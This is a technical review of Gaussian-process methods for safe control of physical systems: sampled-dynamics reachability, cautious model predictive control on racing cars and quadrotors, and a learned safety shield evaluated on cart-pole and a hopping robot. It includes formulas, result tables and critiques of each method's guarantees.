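*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) keeps the connection between steps by drawing complete functions from the GP posterior. Each draw is one possible version of the dynamics, which the planner uses for an entire trajectory. In the example with the unknown gain, one draw might have a gain of 1.07 for both pushes and another 0.94. Every predicted trajectory then ends at the starting point.

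A computer cannot store a random function's value at every input, but predicting a path takes only the values along it. The computer draws the function's value at the first input, adds this value to the data as if someone had measured it, and conditions the GP on it before drawing the value at the next input. This way, the function has the same value if the path returns to the same input.

A finite number of draws will practically never include the true function itself. Prajapat and colleagues therefore ask for one draw that stays within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true function at every input. For a single unknown output, they prove that such a draw exists with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of draws is at least

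$$N=\frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-(C+\phi(\varepsilon))}\big)}.$$

A draw from the zero-mean prior stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ everywhere with probability $e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$, so a larger $\phi(\varepsilon)$ means such draws are rarer. The constant $C$ is an upper bound on half the squared RKHS norm of the difference between the true function and the posterior mean, measured with the posterior kernel.

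The proof first bounds the probability that a single draw is close to the true function. Data concentrate the draws around the posterior mean, so a draw stays within $\varepsilon$ of that mean with probability at least $e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$. The true function differs from the mean, but by a known result about Gaussian processes, shifting the target from one to the other reduces the probability by at most a factor of $e^{-C}$. Each draw is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the true function with probability at least $q=e^{-(C+\phi(\varepsilon))}$.

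The draws are independent, so all $N$ of them fail with probability at most $(1-q)^N$. The formula for $N$ sets this bound to $\delta/2$. The other $\delta/2$ covers the possibility that $C$ is too small, because $C$ is calculated from the GP's confidence intervals.

Like those intervals, the theorem requires a known bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of the true function, and it does not assume that this function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Such draws have infinite norm, but one can still lie within $\varepsilon$ of a function whose norm is finite.

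### How the number of draws grows

If the dynamics have several unknown outputs, the same draw has to be accurate in all of them. The GPs for the outputs are independent, so the success probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The following illustrative figures assume that $C+\phi$ is 5 for each output and that $\delta=0.05$.

| Unknown outputs | Total exponent | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
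| 1 | 5 | about 550 |
| 2 | 10 | about 81,000 |
| 3 | 15 | about 12 million |
| 4 | 20 | about 1.8 billion |

A higher confidence level costs little by comparison. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the first figure from about 550 to about 1,200.

A smaller tolerance can be as expensive as extra outputs. For $d$ inputs and some constant $c$, Prajapat and colleagues derive the upper limits

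$$N=O\Big((1/\varepsilon)^{\,c\,(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^{d}}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad N=O\Big(e^{\,c\,(1/\varepsilon)^{d/\nu}}\Big)$$

for the squared-exponential kernel and the Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$, respectively. The cart and pole has five inputs. With the Matérn kernel for $\nu=5/2$, halving the tolerance multiplies the limit on $\phi$ by four. If $\phi$ was 5 and $C$ is small, that is as costly as going from one output to four.

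The squared-exponential kernel needs fewer draws because its functions are smoother, but only at small tolerances. With five inputs, halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies its limit on $\phi$ by 4.9, while halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 multiplies the limit by 2.3.

The constant $C$ can matter even more, and it depends heavily on noise. The earlier cart example has two measurements, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a norm of at most 2. With $\delta=0.05$, the general formula gives $C\approx38.8$, which alone multiplies the number of draws by about $7\times10^{16}$. Prajapat and colleagues also prove a version for noise that never exceeds a known limit. If that limit is 0.1, $C$ falls to about 2.8 and the factor to 16. Their simulations assume much smaller limits of 0.0001 and 0.000001.

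### One plan for every draw

The controller searches for a single sequence of actions that is safe under all the draws. Each draw predicts its own trajectory, and the controller surrounds each predicted state with a ball to cover the remaining error. If nearby states move apart by at most a factor $L$ per step, and the random disturbance never exceeds $\bar w$, the radius after $k$ steps is in the simplest case

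$$(\varepsilon+\bar w)\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the real trajectory stays inside the balls around one of the draws. The balls still grow exponentially if $L$ exceeds 1, but they start from a much smaller error than the ellipsoids. With $L=1.2$ and $\varepsilon+\bar w=0.001$, the radius after 20 steps is 0.19. In the interval example, which had the same growth factor and an initial error of 0.05, the half-width was 9.33.

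Every trajectory must satisfy the constraints with a margin and end in a terminal set. Prajapat and colleagues require a known action that keeps the system in this set under every draw.

After each action, the controller measures the new state and uses each draw to predict the rest of the plan again from there. It discards a draw if any new prediction differs from the old one by more than is possible for an accurate draw. For the next state, that limit is $\varepsilon+\bar w$. If the limit is 0.02 and a push of 1 moves the cart by exactly 1.00, the controller discards every draw with a gain below 0.98 or above 1.02. It never discards the draw that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true function.

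Discarding draws makes the plans less cautious, and the proof of recursive feasibility also depends on it. Suppose the controller kept a draw with a gain of 1.1 after the cart had moved by only 1.00. Starting that draw from the measured state would produce a trajectory that no earlier plan had checked, and there might be no sequence of actions that is safe for all the draws. The remaining draws stay close to their earlier predictions, and the margins cover the difference. The rest of the old plan, followed by the terminal action, is therefore safe for all of them. If the first planning problem has a solution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the later ones do too, which Koller and colleagues could not prove.

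The method uses a fixed dataset to control a system safely, but it does not explore. It draws its functions once from that data and afterwards only discards them. Vignola and colleagues use sampled dynamics to explore safely.

### The car and pendulum simulations

Prajapat and colleagues first tested their predictions on a simulated car making an emergency lane change. The car had four state coordinates (two for position, one each for heading and speed) and two actions, steering and acceleration. The GPs learned three outputs, which depended only on heading and steering angle, from a regular grid of 45 noise-free data points.

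For one fixed sequence of actions, the researchers computed the set of possible positions with 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws. Each computation covered 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, about three seconds, with $\delta=0.01$. More draws gave a smaller tolerance and a narrower set, and with enough draws the researchers could show that the car would stay between the track boundaries. Beyond a certain number, extra draws reduced the tolerance only slightly.

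The ellipsoids from the 2018 method grew exponentially and were extremely wide after 14 steps, or less than a second. For longer plans, they became too large to compute. The comparison did not include the second prediction rule from 2019, which might have done somewhat better.

The example suited the new method. Planned steering corrections and a well-chosen measure of distance brought $L$ down to 1.0016, so the radius after 51 steps was only about 53 times the one-step error. The researchers also calculated the actions from the true dynamics. The simulation therefore shows how well the method predicts, but not whether it can find a safe manoeuvre or steer the car.

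The second simulation tested the whole controller, which had to bring a pendulum to rest upright without exceeding a limit on its angular velocity. The unknown function had two inputs and one output, and the dataset had 36 points. For a tolerance of 0.002 and $\delta=0.001$, the formula required only 70 draws. The controller balanced the pendulum and satisfied every constraint.

Each control step in the pendulum task lasted 15 milliseconds. The controller ran only one solver iteration per step instead of solving the problem fully, and even this took about 105 milliseconds on a server processor and a fast graphics card. It would have to be about seven times faster to control a real pendulum with 15-millisecond steps.

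### Using fewer draws than the theorem requires

The closed-loop controller used 70 draws. The researchers needed 20 million only for a single picture, which required no optimisation. If the solver's time grew in proportion to the number of draws, 20,000 draws would take about 30 seconds per iteration on the pendulum.

If 70 draws are enough at $\delta=0.001$, each draw has about a 9% chance of matching the true function closely enough. With three unknown outputs of the same difficulty, that chance would be less than 0.1%, and the controller would need about 8,300 draws. The pendulum needs so few because it has a single unknown output, almost no noise, and data that cover the relevant inputs well.

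A controller that can compute only a few draws can still keep the guarantee by accepting a larger tolerance and wider balls. The car's set with 200 draws is valid in this sense, but wider. If the controller keeps narrow margins, it loses the guarantee. In the illustrative table, 70 draws with three unknown outputs give a guaranteed chance of only 0.002% that one of the draws is accurate. Prajapat and colleagues published an earlier controller in 2024 that also planned with sampled functions, and they acknowledge that it had no guarantee for a finite number of draws.

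Even the figure of 70 is partly an estimate, because the theorem's limits on $\phi$ contain unknown constants. The researchers instead estimated the probability by counting how many draws from the posterior stayed within $\varepsilon$ of its mean. This estimate is also less pessimistic than the formula, which uses the prior, because the data have already narrowed the posterior.

The true chance of success may be much higher than the guaranteed one, because the theorem requires a draw that is accurate at every input, while a plan visits only a few of them. A controller with too few draws for the guarantee may therefore be safe in practice, but this has to be tested on the particular system.

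## A racing car with a Gaussian process for what physics misses

Prajapat and colleagues' controller took about 105 milliseconds per step for a pendulum, but a racing car needs new commands about every 20 milliseconds. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) reached that rate on a remote-controlled miniature car in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*. Their cautious MPC turns the GP's standard deviation into a safety margin, but it uses approximations that take little compute and has no backup policy.

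### What the GP has to learn

As in Koller and colleagues' method, the GP learns only the error $g$ of a known physical model $f$:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)+B\,\big(g(x_t,u_t)+w_t\big).$$

The matrix $B$ determines which state coordinates the error affects. The car's six state coordinates are its two position coordinates, heading, forward velocity, sideways velocity and yaw rate (how fast the heading changes). The actions are motor power and steering angle. The physical model treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and uses a simplified formula for the tyre forces.

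Position and heading follow from the velocities by geometry, so the GP doesn't need to learn them. It therefore has three outputs, the errors in the two velocities and the yaw rate. Its inputs are the two velocities, the yaw rate and the two actions. Hewing and colleagues leave out position because they assume the tyres behave the same everywhere on the track. A GP for the whole transition would need eight inputs and six outputs instead of five and three.

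Each data point is a measured change minus the one the physical model predicted. If the model predicts a yaw rate of 3.0 radians per second and the car reaches 2.8, the data point is −0.2. A measurement from one corner helps in any other corner that the car takes with similar speed and steering. The drawback is that the GP cannot represent a wet patch, whose effect would look like noise.

A GP is well suited to modelling the physical model's error. Tyre forces mostly change gradually with speed and steering, so a smooth kernel is a reasonable choice. The GP also needs far fewer data points with five inputs than it would with eight. Where the GP has no data nearby, the controller falls back on the physical model.

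### Predicting uncertainty with tangents

The controller plans 30 steps of 20 milliseconds, or 0.6 seconds ahead. It describes each predicted state by a Gaussian with mean $\bar x_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and replaces both the physical model and the GP's mean by their tangents at $\bar x_k$:

$$\bar x_{k+1}=f(\bar x_k,u_k)+B\,\mu_n(\bar x_k,u_k),$$
$$\Sigma_{k+1}=A_k\Sigma_kA_k^\top+B\,\big(\Sigma_n(\bar x_k,u_k)+\Sigma_w\big)B^\top,\qquad A_k=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+B\,\frac{\partial\mu_n}{\partial x}.$$

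The first term of the covariance carries the existing uncertainty forward. The second adds the GP's own variances $\Sigma_n$ and the noise $\Sigma_w$.

A method that takes even less computation ignores the GP's slope in $A_k$, so it can badly overestimate or underestimate later errors. Suppose the physical model leaves a velocity error unchanged from step to step, but the GP has learned a friction that reduces it by a fifth each step. After ten steps only 11% of the error remains, while this method predicts that all of it does. If the GP's slope had the opposite sign, the error would grow sixfold and the method would still predict no change.

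PILCO learned less reliably with linearisation than with moment matching. Linearisation is less of a problem for the car, because it measures its state every 20 milliseconds and predicts less than a second ahead, so the predicted distributions have little time to spread. In a one-step test, Hewing and colleagues found the two methods qualitatively similar.

Like PILCO, the formula assumes that the model's errors at different steps are independent. In a long corner, the inputs hardly change and nearly the same error recurs, so the car's position can be much more uncertain than the formula indicates.

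### Narrowing the track

The car must stay within a distance $r$ of the centreline, where $r$ is half the track's width. The planner applies a stricter limit to the predicted mean position $\bar p_k$:

$$\lVert\bar p_k-c_k\rVert\le r-\kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_k^{p})}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the corresponding point on the centreline and $\Sigma_k^{p}$ is the covariance of the position. Its largest eigenvalue is $\lambda_{\max}$, so $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$ is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. With $r=20$ cm, a standard deviation of 2 cm and $\kappa=1$, the mean position must stay within 18 cm of the centreline.

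Hewing and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1, which is a thin margin. If the planned position lies on the edge of the narrowed track and its uncertainty is greatest in the direction of the wall, the predicted Gaussian gives the car about a 16% chance of being beyond the wall. They also applied the margin only to the first 20 steps, and for the last ten they required only the mean position to be on the track. Frequent replanning makes both choices less risky, because the controller revises a plan thirty times before the car would reach the end of it.

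### Fitting the calculation into 20 milliseconds

Computing a GP's variance takes time proportional to the square of the number of data points, and the planner needs variances along the whole plan. Hewing and colleagues summarised their 325 points with ten inducing points, a small set of inputs that stands in for the full dataset. This cuts the time to compute each variance by a factor of roughly a thousand.

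They place these ten inputs at regular intervals along the previous plan and move them at every control step. The new plan usually lies close to the old one, so the approximation is accurate where the planner uses it. It is less accurate elsewhere, but this matters little unless the plan changes abruptly.

The controller also calculates the covariances from the previous plan and keeps them fixed while it searches for a new plan. The solver then treats the track's width as a known number at each step, but it does not account for how slowing down would reduce the uncertainty and widen the usable track. That effect appears only in the next control step.

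### Results on the miniature car

The car first drove with only the poorly tuned physical model and lightly hit the track boundaries several times. Hewing and colleagues trained the GP on data from these runs, then drove 20 laps with each controller to compare them.

| | Physical model alone | With the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
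| Average solution time | 18.2 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Solutions within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

With the GP, the prediction error, a unitless measure that combines several state coordinates, fell by more than half, and the average lap became 7% faster. The solver also finished on time more often, even though the GP adds computation. Hewing and colleagues explain that the controller without the GP often had to replan drastically after the car had strayed from its prediction. That controller also reached higher top speeds, but then braked too late for slow corners.

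The evidence on safety is weaker. The plotted paths were much more consistent when the controller used the GP, but the paper doesn't report how many collisions either controller had. It also doesn't test the GP's correction without the margin, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from better predictions and how much from the margin.

The same paper includes a more direct test of a constraint, a simulation in which an underwater vehicle had to change its pitch angle, first to 30 degrees and later to 45, without falling more than 10 degrees below the target. A controller with a linear model broke the limit during both changes. The GP controller used a margin of two standard deviations and kept to the limit better, although it began without real data and learned during the run.

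### Choosing which data to keep

The underwater vehicle used the simplest rule for limiting the data. Its controller stored one measurement in every five, kept 30, and dropped the oldest when a new one arrived. At ten control steps per second, the GP's data covered the last 15 seconds. On a racing car, this rule would fill the memory with nearly identical points on a long straight and discard the points from the last corner just before the car reached the next one.

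Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing*, therefore selected data points by how informative they were. Their car was a full-size driverless racer from the student team AMZ at ETH Zurich. The controller learned while driving and kept a dictionary of 300 points. Lap times fell by 10%, a somewhat larger gain than on the miniature car, and the car remained safe in the tests.

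Baader, Bergerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless*, use a dictionary of the same kind on a 195 kg electric car built for a student competition. A new measurement enters the dictionary only if the GP's largest predictive variance at that input exceeds a threshold. If the dictionary is full, the controller removes the point with the lowest score,

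$$s_m=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(t-t_m)^2}{2\eta}\Big)\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_m),$$

where $t-t_m$ is the point's age and $\Sigma_m$ is the model covariance associated with it. If $\sqrt\eta$ is 60 seconds, a two-minute-old point needs about 7.4 times the variance of a fresh one to have the same score. A separate test rejects implausibly large errors, which probably come from a faulty sensor.

The entry rule is weak when conditions change, because a GP's variance does not depend on the measured values. If it starts to rain, the variance stays just as low at familiar speeds and steering angles, and the rule can reject the measurements that would correct the GP. The age factor helps only when another new point forces a removal.

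Scarce data also cause a problem at the start of a run. According to Baader and colleagues, a model corrected only by an online GP becomes accurate from the second lap, and dangerous behaviour in the first lap may force an emergency stop. They add a linear Bayesian regression between the physical model and the GP. The regression learns from earlier runs in other weather and on other surfaces, so it can provide a rough correction and an uncertainty estimate from the start. The GP then learns only what is specific to that day. They report up to 57% better prediction accuracy than existing approaches.

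They rejected neural networks because student teams rarely have time to collect a large and varied dataset, and because a last-minute repair can change the car in ways that make a network's predictions dangerous and hard to interpret. Both reasons rest on the teams' circumstances rather than a direct comparison, and other researchers have driven a small race car with ensembles of neural networks.

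### The guarantees that cautious MPC gives up

Hewing and colleagues judged strict bounds, such as the ellipsoids that Koller and colleagues use, too conservative and too slow. They instead estimate the spread of states with Gaussians, which may be too narrow. The constraint applies to each step separately, with no limit on the probability of a collision somewhere in a lap. The confidence theorem does not apply, because the car uses a fixed $\kappa$ of 1, fitted length-scales and ten inducing points.

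The missing backup may matter more in practice. The method does not require plans to end in a safe set, and in Koller and colleagues' cart-pole test a cautious MPC of this general type failed in at least 10% of episodes. The miniature car did better on its track, where 325 measurements covered the driving it had to do, but those measurements came from laps with collisions. The method can therefore improve a system that already runs and whose failures are tolerable, but it offers no safe way to gather the first data.

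### Recent uses on quadrotors and cars

Quadrotor mechanics are similarly well known, and the remaining errors are small and smooth. Badakis, Lazar and Tóth (2026), in *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation*, control a miniature quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.1, 50 times a second from a separate computer. A rigid-body model predicts nine state coordinates, and GPs correct the three velocities. The GPs take ten inputs: three velocities, three angles and four commands.

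Four inducing points per GP were enough, since adding more hardly reduced the tracking error in simulation. The physics model there mainly lacked air resistance, which varies simply with the inputs. Ten inputs would be a lot for a complicated function, so the number of inputs alone is a poor guide to whether a GP will work.

In their simulations of a quadrotor flying a fast figure-of-eight, the GP reduced the tracking error from 230 mm to about 30 mm. With a standard nonlinear solver, linearised predictions and fixed covariances, the GP raised the solution time only from 8.5 to 8.65 milliseconds. With moment matching, optimising the covariances along with the plan took 539 milliseconds, compared with 11 when the controller fixed them in advance. A faster formulation by Badakis and colleagues reduced these times to 114 and 6.5 milliseconds. Optimising the covariances hardly changed the tracking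 error, but the quadrotor's position had no limits in this test, so the test did not measure how much a more accurate covariance would help near a wall. They also flew a real Crazyflie with a screw attached to change its mass and balance.

*MAP2* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places the GP after the planner on a real one-tenth-scale car. The planner leaves out tyre forces and outputs a sideways acceleration. A lookup table based on a tyre model converts this into a steering angle, which the GP then corrects. Because the GP runs once per control cycle instead of at every step of a plan, it can use 200 inducing points and still take only 2 of the roughly 9 milliseconds in each cycle.

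At the highest speed setting on one of two tracks, the GP correction reduced the car's average distance from the intended path from 14.3 to 10.6 cm and shortened the lap by 1.1%. On the other track, it reduced this error by 7%. At the lowest speed on that track, it slightly increased the error, from 4.7 to 5.0 cm, presumably because the table was already accurate enough for gentle driving.

| Work | Vehicle | GP inputs | GP outputs | Inducing points | Control cycle |
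|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewing and colleagues | miniature race car | 5 | 3 | 10 | 20 ms |
| Badakis and colleagues | miniature quadrotor | 10 | 3 | 4 per output | 20 ms |
| Huang and colleagues | one-tenth-scale race car | 7 | 1 | 200 | about 9 ms |

Huang and colleagues use only the GP's mean, so its uncertainty does not affect how the car drives. Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024) observe in *L4acados* that GP-based controllers mostly leave the covariances out of the optimisation or fix them from the previous plan, as the miniature car's controller did. Their software calculates the covariances fast enough for real-time use, and they applied it to a miniature race car and to a full-size vehicle making a standard lane change. When a controller discards the variance altogether, the reason to use a GP is that it gives accurate corrections from little data, and another regression method that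 matched them would work equally well.

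## A 2026 safety shield, from cart-pole to a hopping robot

Goodall and Belardinelli use GPs to learn the whole transition from data, whereas the GP controllers for racing cars and quadrotors start from a good physical model. Their method also needs a backup policy from the start, which those controllers don't have. A neural network chooses the actions, and a shield checks each one before the system takes it. If the GPs predict that the backup policy could still bring the system to safety afterwards, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead.

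Koller and colleagues' controller searches for a safe plan at every step, whereas the shield only accepts or rejects one proposed action. The safety argument therefore requires no assumptions about the network, so nobody has to verify the network.

### The check before every action

The backup policy is a linear rule that pushes the system towards an equilibrium, such as a cart at rest in the middle of its rail with the pole upright. Around the equilibrium lies an invariant set, which the system never leaves under the backup policy. This set must lie inside the safe set and contain every starting state. It is usually much smaller than the safe set, so the shield lets the system leave it as long as the system can return within $N$ steps, 20 by default. At every step:

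1. The network proposes an action for the measured state.
2. The GPs predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state under that action, allowing for sensor noise.
3. They predict the remaining steps under the backup policy, using moment matching as in PILCO.
4. The shield surrounds each predicted mean with an ellipsoid whose radius is $z$ standard deviations and checks that it lies in the safe set.
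5. It checks that the last ellipsoid lies in the invariant set.
6. If every check passes, the system takes the proposed action. If not, the backup policy acts for this step, and the procedure starts again at the next one.

For example, the pole must stay within 0.2095 radians of the vertical. With $z=3.72$, a predicted angle of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.012 give an upper bound of 0.195, which passes. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the upper bound is 0.224, and the shield rejects the action.

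The network chooses only the first action, when the state is almost exactly known. The backup policy chooses every later action, when uncertainty about the state makes the action uncertain too. For a linear policy, the action's uncertainty can be calculated with an exact formula.

### A failure budget for every step

The user chooses an acceptable probability $\epsilon$ of a violation during an episode of $T$ steps, and each step gets an equal share, $\epsilon_t=\epsilon/T$. The radius $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\epsilon_t$. For cart-pole, $\epsilon=0.02$ and $T=200$ give $\epsilon_t=10^{-4}$ and $z\approx3.72$.

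The safety argument resembles Koller and colleagues'. If a check fails, the backup policy follows the return certified by the last successful check, and each certified return succeeds with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$. The $\epsilon_t$ sum to at most $\epsilon$, so the probability of a violation during the episode is at most $\epsilon$.

For an episode with no fixed end, the shares can shrink over time, for example as $\epsilon/\big((t+1)^2\pi^2\big)$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the share after 1,000 steps is about $10^{-8}$, but the radius has only grown to 5.6. A smaller share takes no extra computation, whereas checking the action on random trajectories would take about 46,000 trajectories for a share of $10^{-4}$ and 99% confidence, and ten times as many for $10^{-5}$.

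### Results on ten simulated tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with four other methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian limit the expected cost and use no prior knowledge of the system. Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) and its extension DMPS also use a backup policy, but they are given the exact dynamics, and the researchers removed all noise and disturbances when testing them. The table gives the average return over five runs at the end of training. The percentages are the probability of staying safe, which was 100% on every task for the GP shield, MPS and DMPS.

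| Task | GP shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Cart-pole, keep moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
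| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90%) | 33.4 (15%) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Road, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Road, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (97%) | 24.1 (7%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The proven lower limits on safety are 90% for mountain car and Hopper and 98% or 99% elsewhere. (The table's caption gives a share of $10^{-5}$ per step, but most of these limits correspond to $10^{-4}$.)

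Goodall and Belardinelli count seven tasks on which the shield had the highest return of the perfectly safe methods. Two of these, balancing and Hopper, are ties. In four of the other five, the shield's lead over the runner-up is smaller than the standard errors. The lead is clear only on the one-dimensional road, where it is about 1%. Still, the shield roughly matched two methods that were given the exact dynamics, which is a good result.

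They attribute the violations of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian to constraints that hold only in expectation, but this cannot explain the worst cases. PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of 0.01 on expected cost, and a policy that breaks the rule in every episode also far exceeds that limit. The algorithm failed to meet its own constraint, so those rows are weak evidence about which definition of safety is better.

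The six obstacle and road tasks are easy for both a GP and a backup policy. The system is a point whose velocity changes in proportion to the applied force, so the dynamics are linear apart from small disturbances. The backup policy brakes. In the road tasks, where the only rule is a speed limit, the invariant set is the whole safe set.

Caution reduced return the most on the second cart-pole task, which rewards movement. CPO's return there was five times the shield's, and its final policy was 98% safe, the level that the shield's theorem guarantees. But CPO has no such guarantee, and it had no protection during training. DMPS had a return of only 65 even with exact dynamics, so a better model would probably not have let the shield match CPO's return. A plausible reason is that the cart is allowed to move only as far and as fast as the backup policy can undo within $N$ steps.

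### Violations early in training

The safety figures in the table describe the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations earlier in training, which they attribute to GPs that were not yet calibrated. They show these violations in learning curves but do not give a count. Training also begins with random actions, which the shield does not check.

A lack of data should not by itself cause violations. If the GPs are very uncertain, the ellipsoids are large, the checks fail, and the backup policy keeps the system in its invariant set. A violation means the shield accepted an action it should have rejected, which suggests that the early GPs were overconfident. One possible cause is that the researchers fit the length-scales by marginal likelihood, which is unreliable with little data.

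The shield also has to stay in place after training, because the trained network was still unsafe without it. The network did learn quickly, by training on short trajectories simulated with the GP model. On cart-pole, it reached its best performance with less than a tenth of the interaction that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian needed.

### How long a check takes

The appendix gives computation times only for cart-pole. With 1,000 data points, choosing one action took 0.75 seconds for $N=5$, 1.65 seconds for $N=20$ and 6.5 seconds for $N=100$. A sparse GP with 5,000 points took 2.4 seconds for $N=20$. The miniature racing car needed a command every 20 milliseconds, about 80 times faster than the 1.65 seconds of the default check.

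Sampling was slower at high confidence. With 1,000 data points and $N=20$, sampling 1,000 trajectories took 3.2 seconds, and sampling 5,000 took 36 seconds. 5,000 trajectories are enough only for a share of about $10^{-3}$.

Some of the shield's computing time may be avoidable. The software runs a numerical optimiser to check whether an ellipsoid lies on the right side of a flat boundary, although a simple formula would give the answer.

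### Testing the proof's assumptions

The theorem assumes that the GPs are calibrated, meaning that, for some multiplier $\beta$, the prediction error never exceeds $\beta$ times the sum of the predicted variances. Almost any model satisfies this if $\beta$ is large enough. The shield never uses $\beta$; its ellipsoids have radius $z$, which comes from the normal distribution alone. The argument therefore holds only if errors are no larger than the predicted Gaussians imply. The confidence theorem for GPs does not guarantee this, since its multiplier can easily exceed 3.72.

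An earlier GP safeguard, described in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022), correctly includes $\beta$ in the test that each action has to pass. It multiplies $\beta$ by the sum of the standard deviations, not of the variances. The difference is large for an accurate model, because a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to a variance of only 0.0001.

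Another assumption is that each predicted state's true distribution is close enough to a Gaussian for its skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (tail weight) to be negligible. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this on 5,000 sampled trajectories per task. Most predicted steps passed on cart-pole, mountain car and the roads, but 13 of 21 failed on the first obstacle task and 13 of 20 on the other three. They did not report the test for Hopper.

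With 5,000 samples, the test detects even slight departures from a Gaussian, so a failure may be harmless. A pass is not very reassuring either, because the shield depends on events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 samples contain an average of only 0.5 such events. The samples also came from the GP, so the test cannot reveal an error in the GP itself. Like PILCO, the shield treats the model's errors at different steps as independent.

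The radius of the ellipsoids is a separate problem. Suppose the constraint is a single linear limit, $a^\top x\le b$. An ellipsoid of radius $z$ satisfies it if

$$a^\top\mu+z\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}\le b,$$

and then a Gaussian state breaks the limit with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, in any number of dimensions. But the proof relies on a stronger claim, that each ellipsoid contains at least $1-\epsilon_t$ of the probability. This is false in more than one dimension. With $z=3.72$, the ellipsoid contains 99.2% of a Gaussian in cart-pole's four dimensions and only about 76% in Hopper's 11. To contain 99.99% in 11 dimensions, the radius would have to be 6.1. (The listed default radius is 3.82, which raises the 76% to about 80%.)

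The actual risk is lower than these percentages suggest, because most of the missing probability lies in directions with no limit to break. The risk can still exceed the budget. Cart-pole has four limits, two on position and two on angle, and each check covers 20 predicted steps. In the worst case, the failure probability of one check is 80 times $\epsilon_t$, or 0.8%. Over 200 actions, the total exceeds 100%, so the bound gives no safety guarantee.

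This flaw is easy to repair. Dividing $\epsilon_t$ among the 80 conditions raises the radius from 3.72 to 4.71, and including the sides of the invariant set would raise it slightly more. The larger ellipsoids would make the shield reject more actions.

### The robot that stood still

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has 11 coordinates, and its action is three joint torques. The safety rule requires the torso to stay above a height of 0.7 and within 0.2 radians of vertical. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

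The shield's return was exactly 1,000 in all five runs, with no violations. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the shield intervened at every step. The neural network never acted, and the robot stood still under its backup policy for the whole episode. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright, and there were no violations because the linear controller was in control throughout.

They blame the invariant set. They derived the backup policy from a linear approximation of the dynamics around a standing pose, then looked for the largest ellipsoid of states that the robot did not leave. This ellipsoid was small because the backup policy could not keep the robot inside a larger one. The shield accepts an action only if the predicted state after 100 steps is in this set, and nearly every state failed that test.

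The method for finding the set also weakens the guarantee. The researchers tested each candidate ellipsoid with 256 simulated trajectories. Even if all 256 stayed inside, the test shows only with 95% confidence that no more than about 1.2% of trajectories would leave. The researchers then used a smaller box inside the ellipsoid. A robot that starts in the box may leave it while staying in the ellipsoid, so the box need not be invariant.

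MPS and DMPS are the best evidence that the GP was not the problem. Both had the exact dynamics and also scored exactly 1,000, so a perfect model was evidently not enough to make the robot hop. Hopping is a repeated cycle of take-off and landing, and a linear controller designed for standing cannot be expected to regain control of the robot in mid-air.

The experiment also doesn't show that GPs can handle 11 state coordinates. A shield that rejects every action gives the same result whether the GP is accurate or useless. Apart from the initial random actions, the GPs' data came from a robot standing still, so they barely had to model take-off or landing. An abrupt landing would also be hard to model with their squared-exponential kernel.

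Computation time would be a problem even with a better backup policy. A 100-step check takes 6.5 seconds on cart-pole. At that speed, one Hopper episode would take 1.8 hours, but the moment-matching formula implies that each predicted step for Hopper needs about 21 times as many operations as for cart-pole with the same amount of data.

### Doing without a ready-made backup

For cart-pole and mountain car, as for Hopper, the researchers computed the backup policy and the invariant set from the true dynamics. The method as a whole therefore relies on the true dynamics, although the GPs start without them. On a real machine, an engineer would have to derive both the policy and the set from an approximate model, and the shield cannot detect whether the resulting set is invariant.

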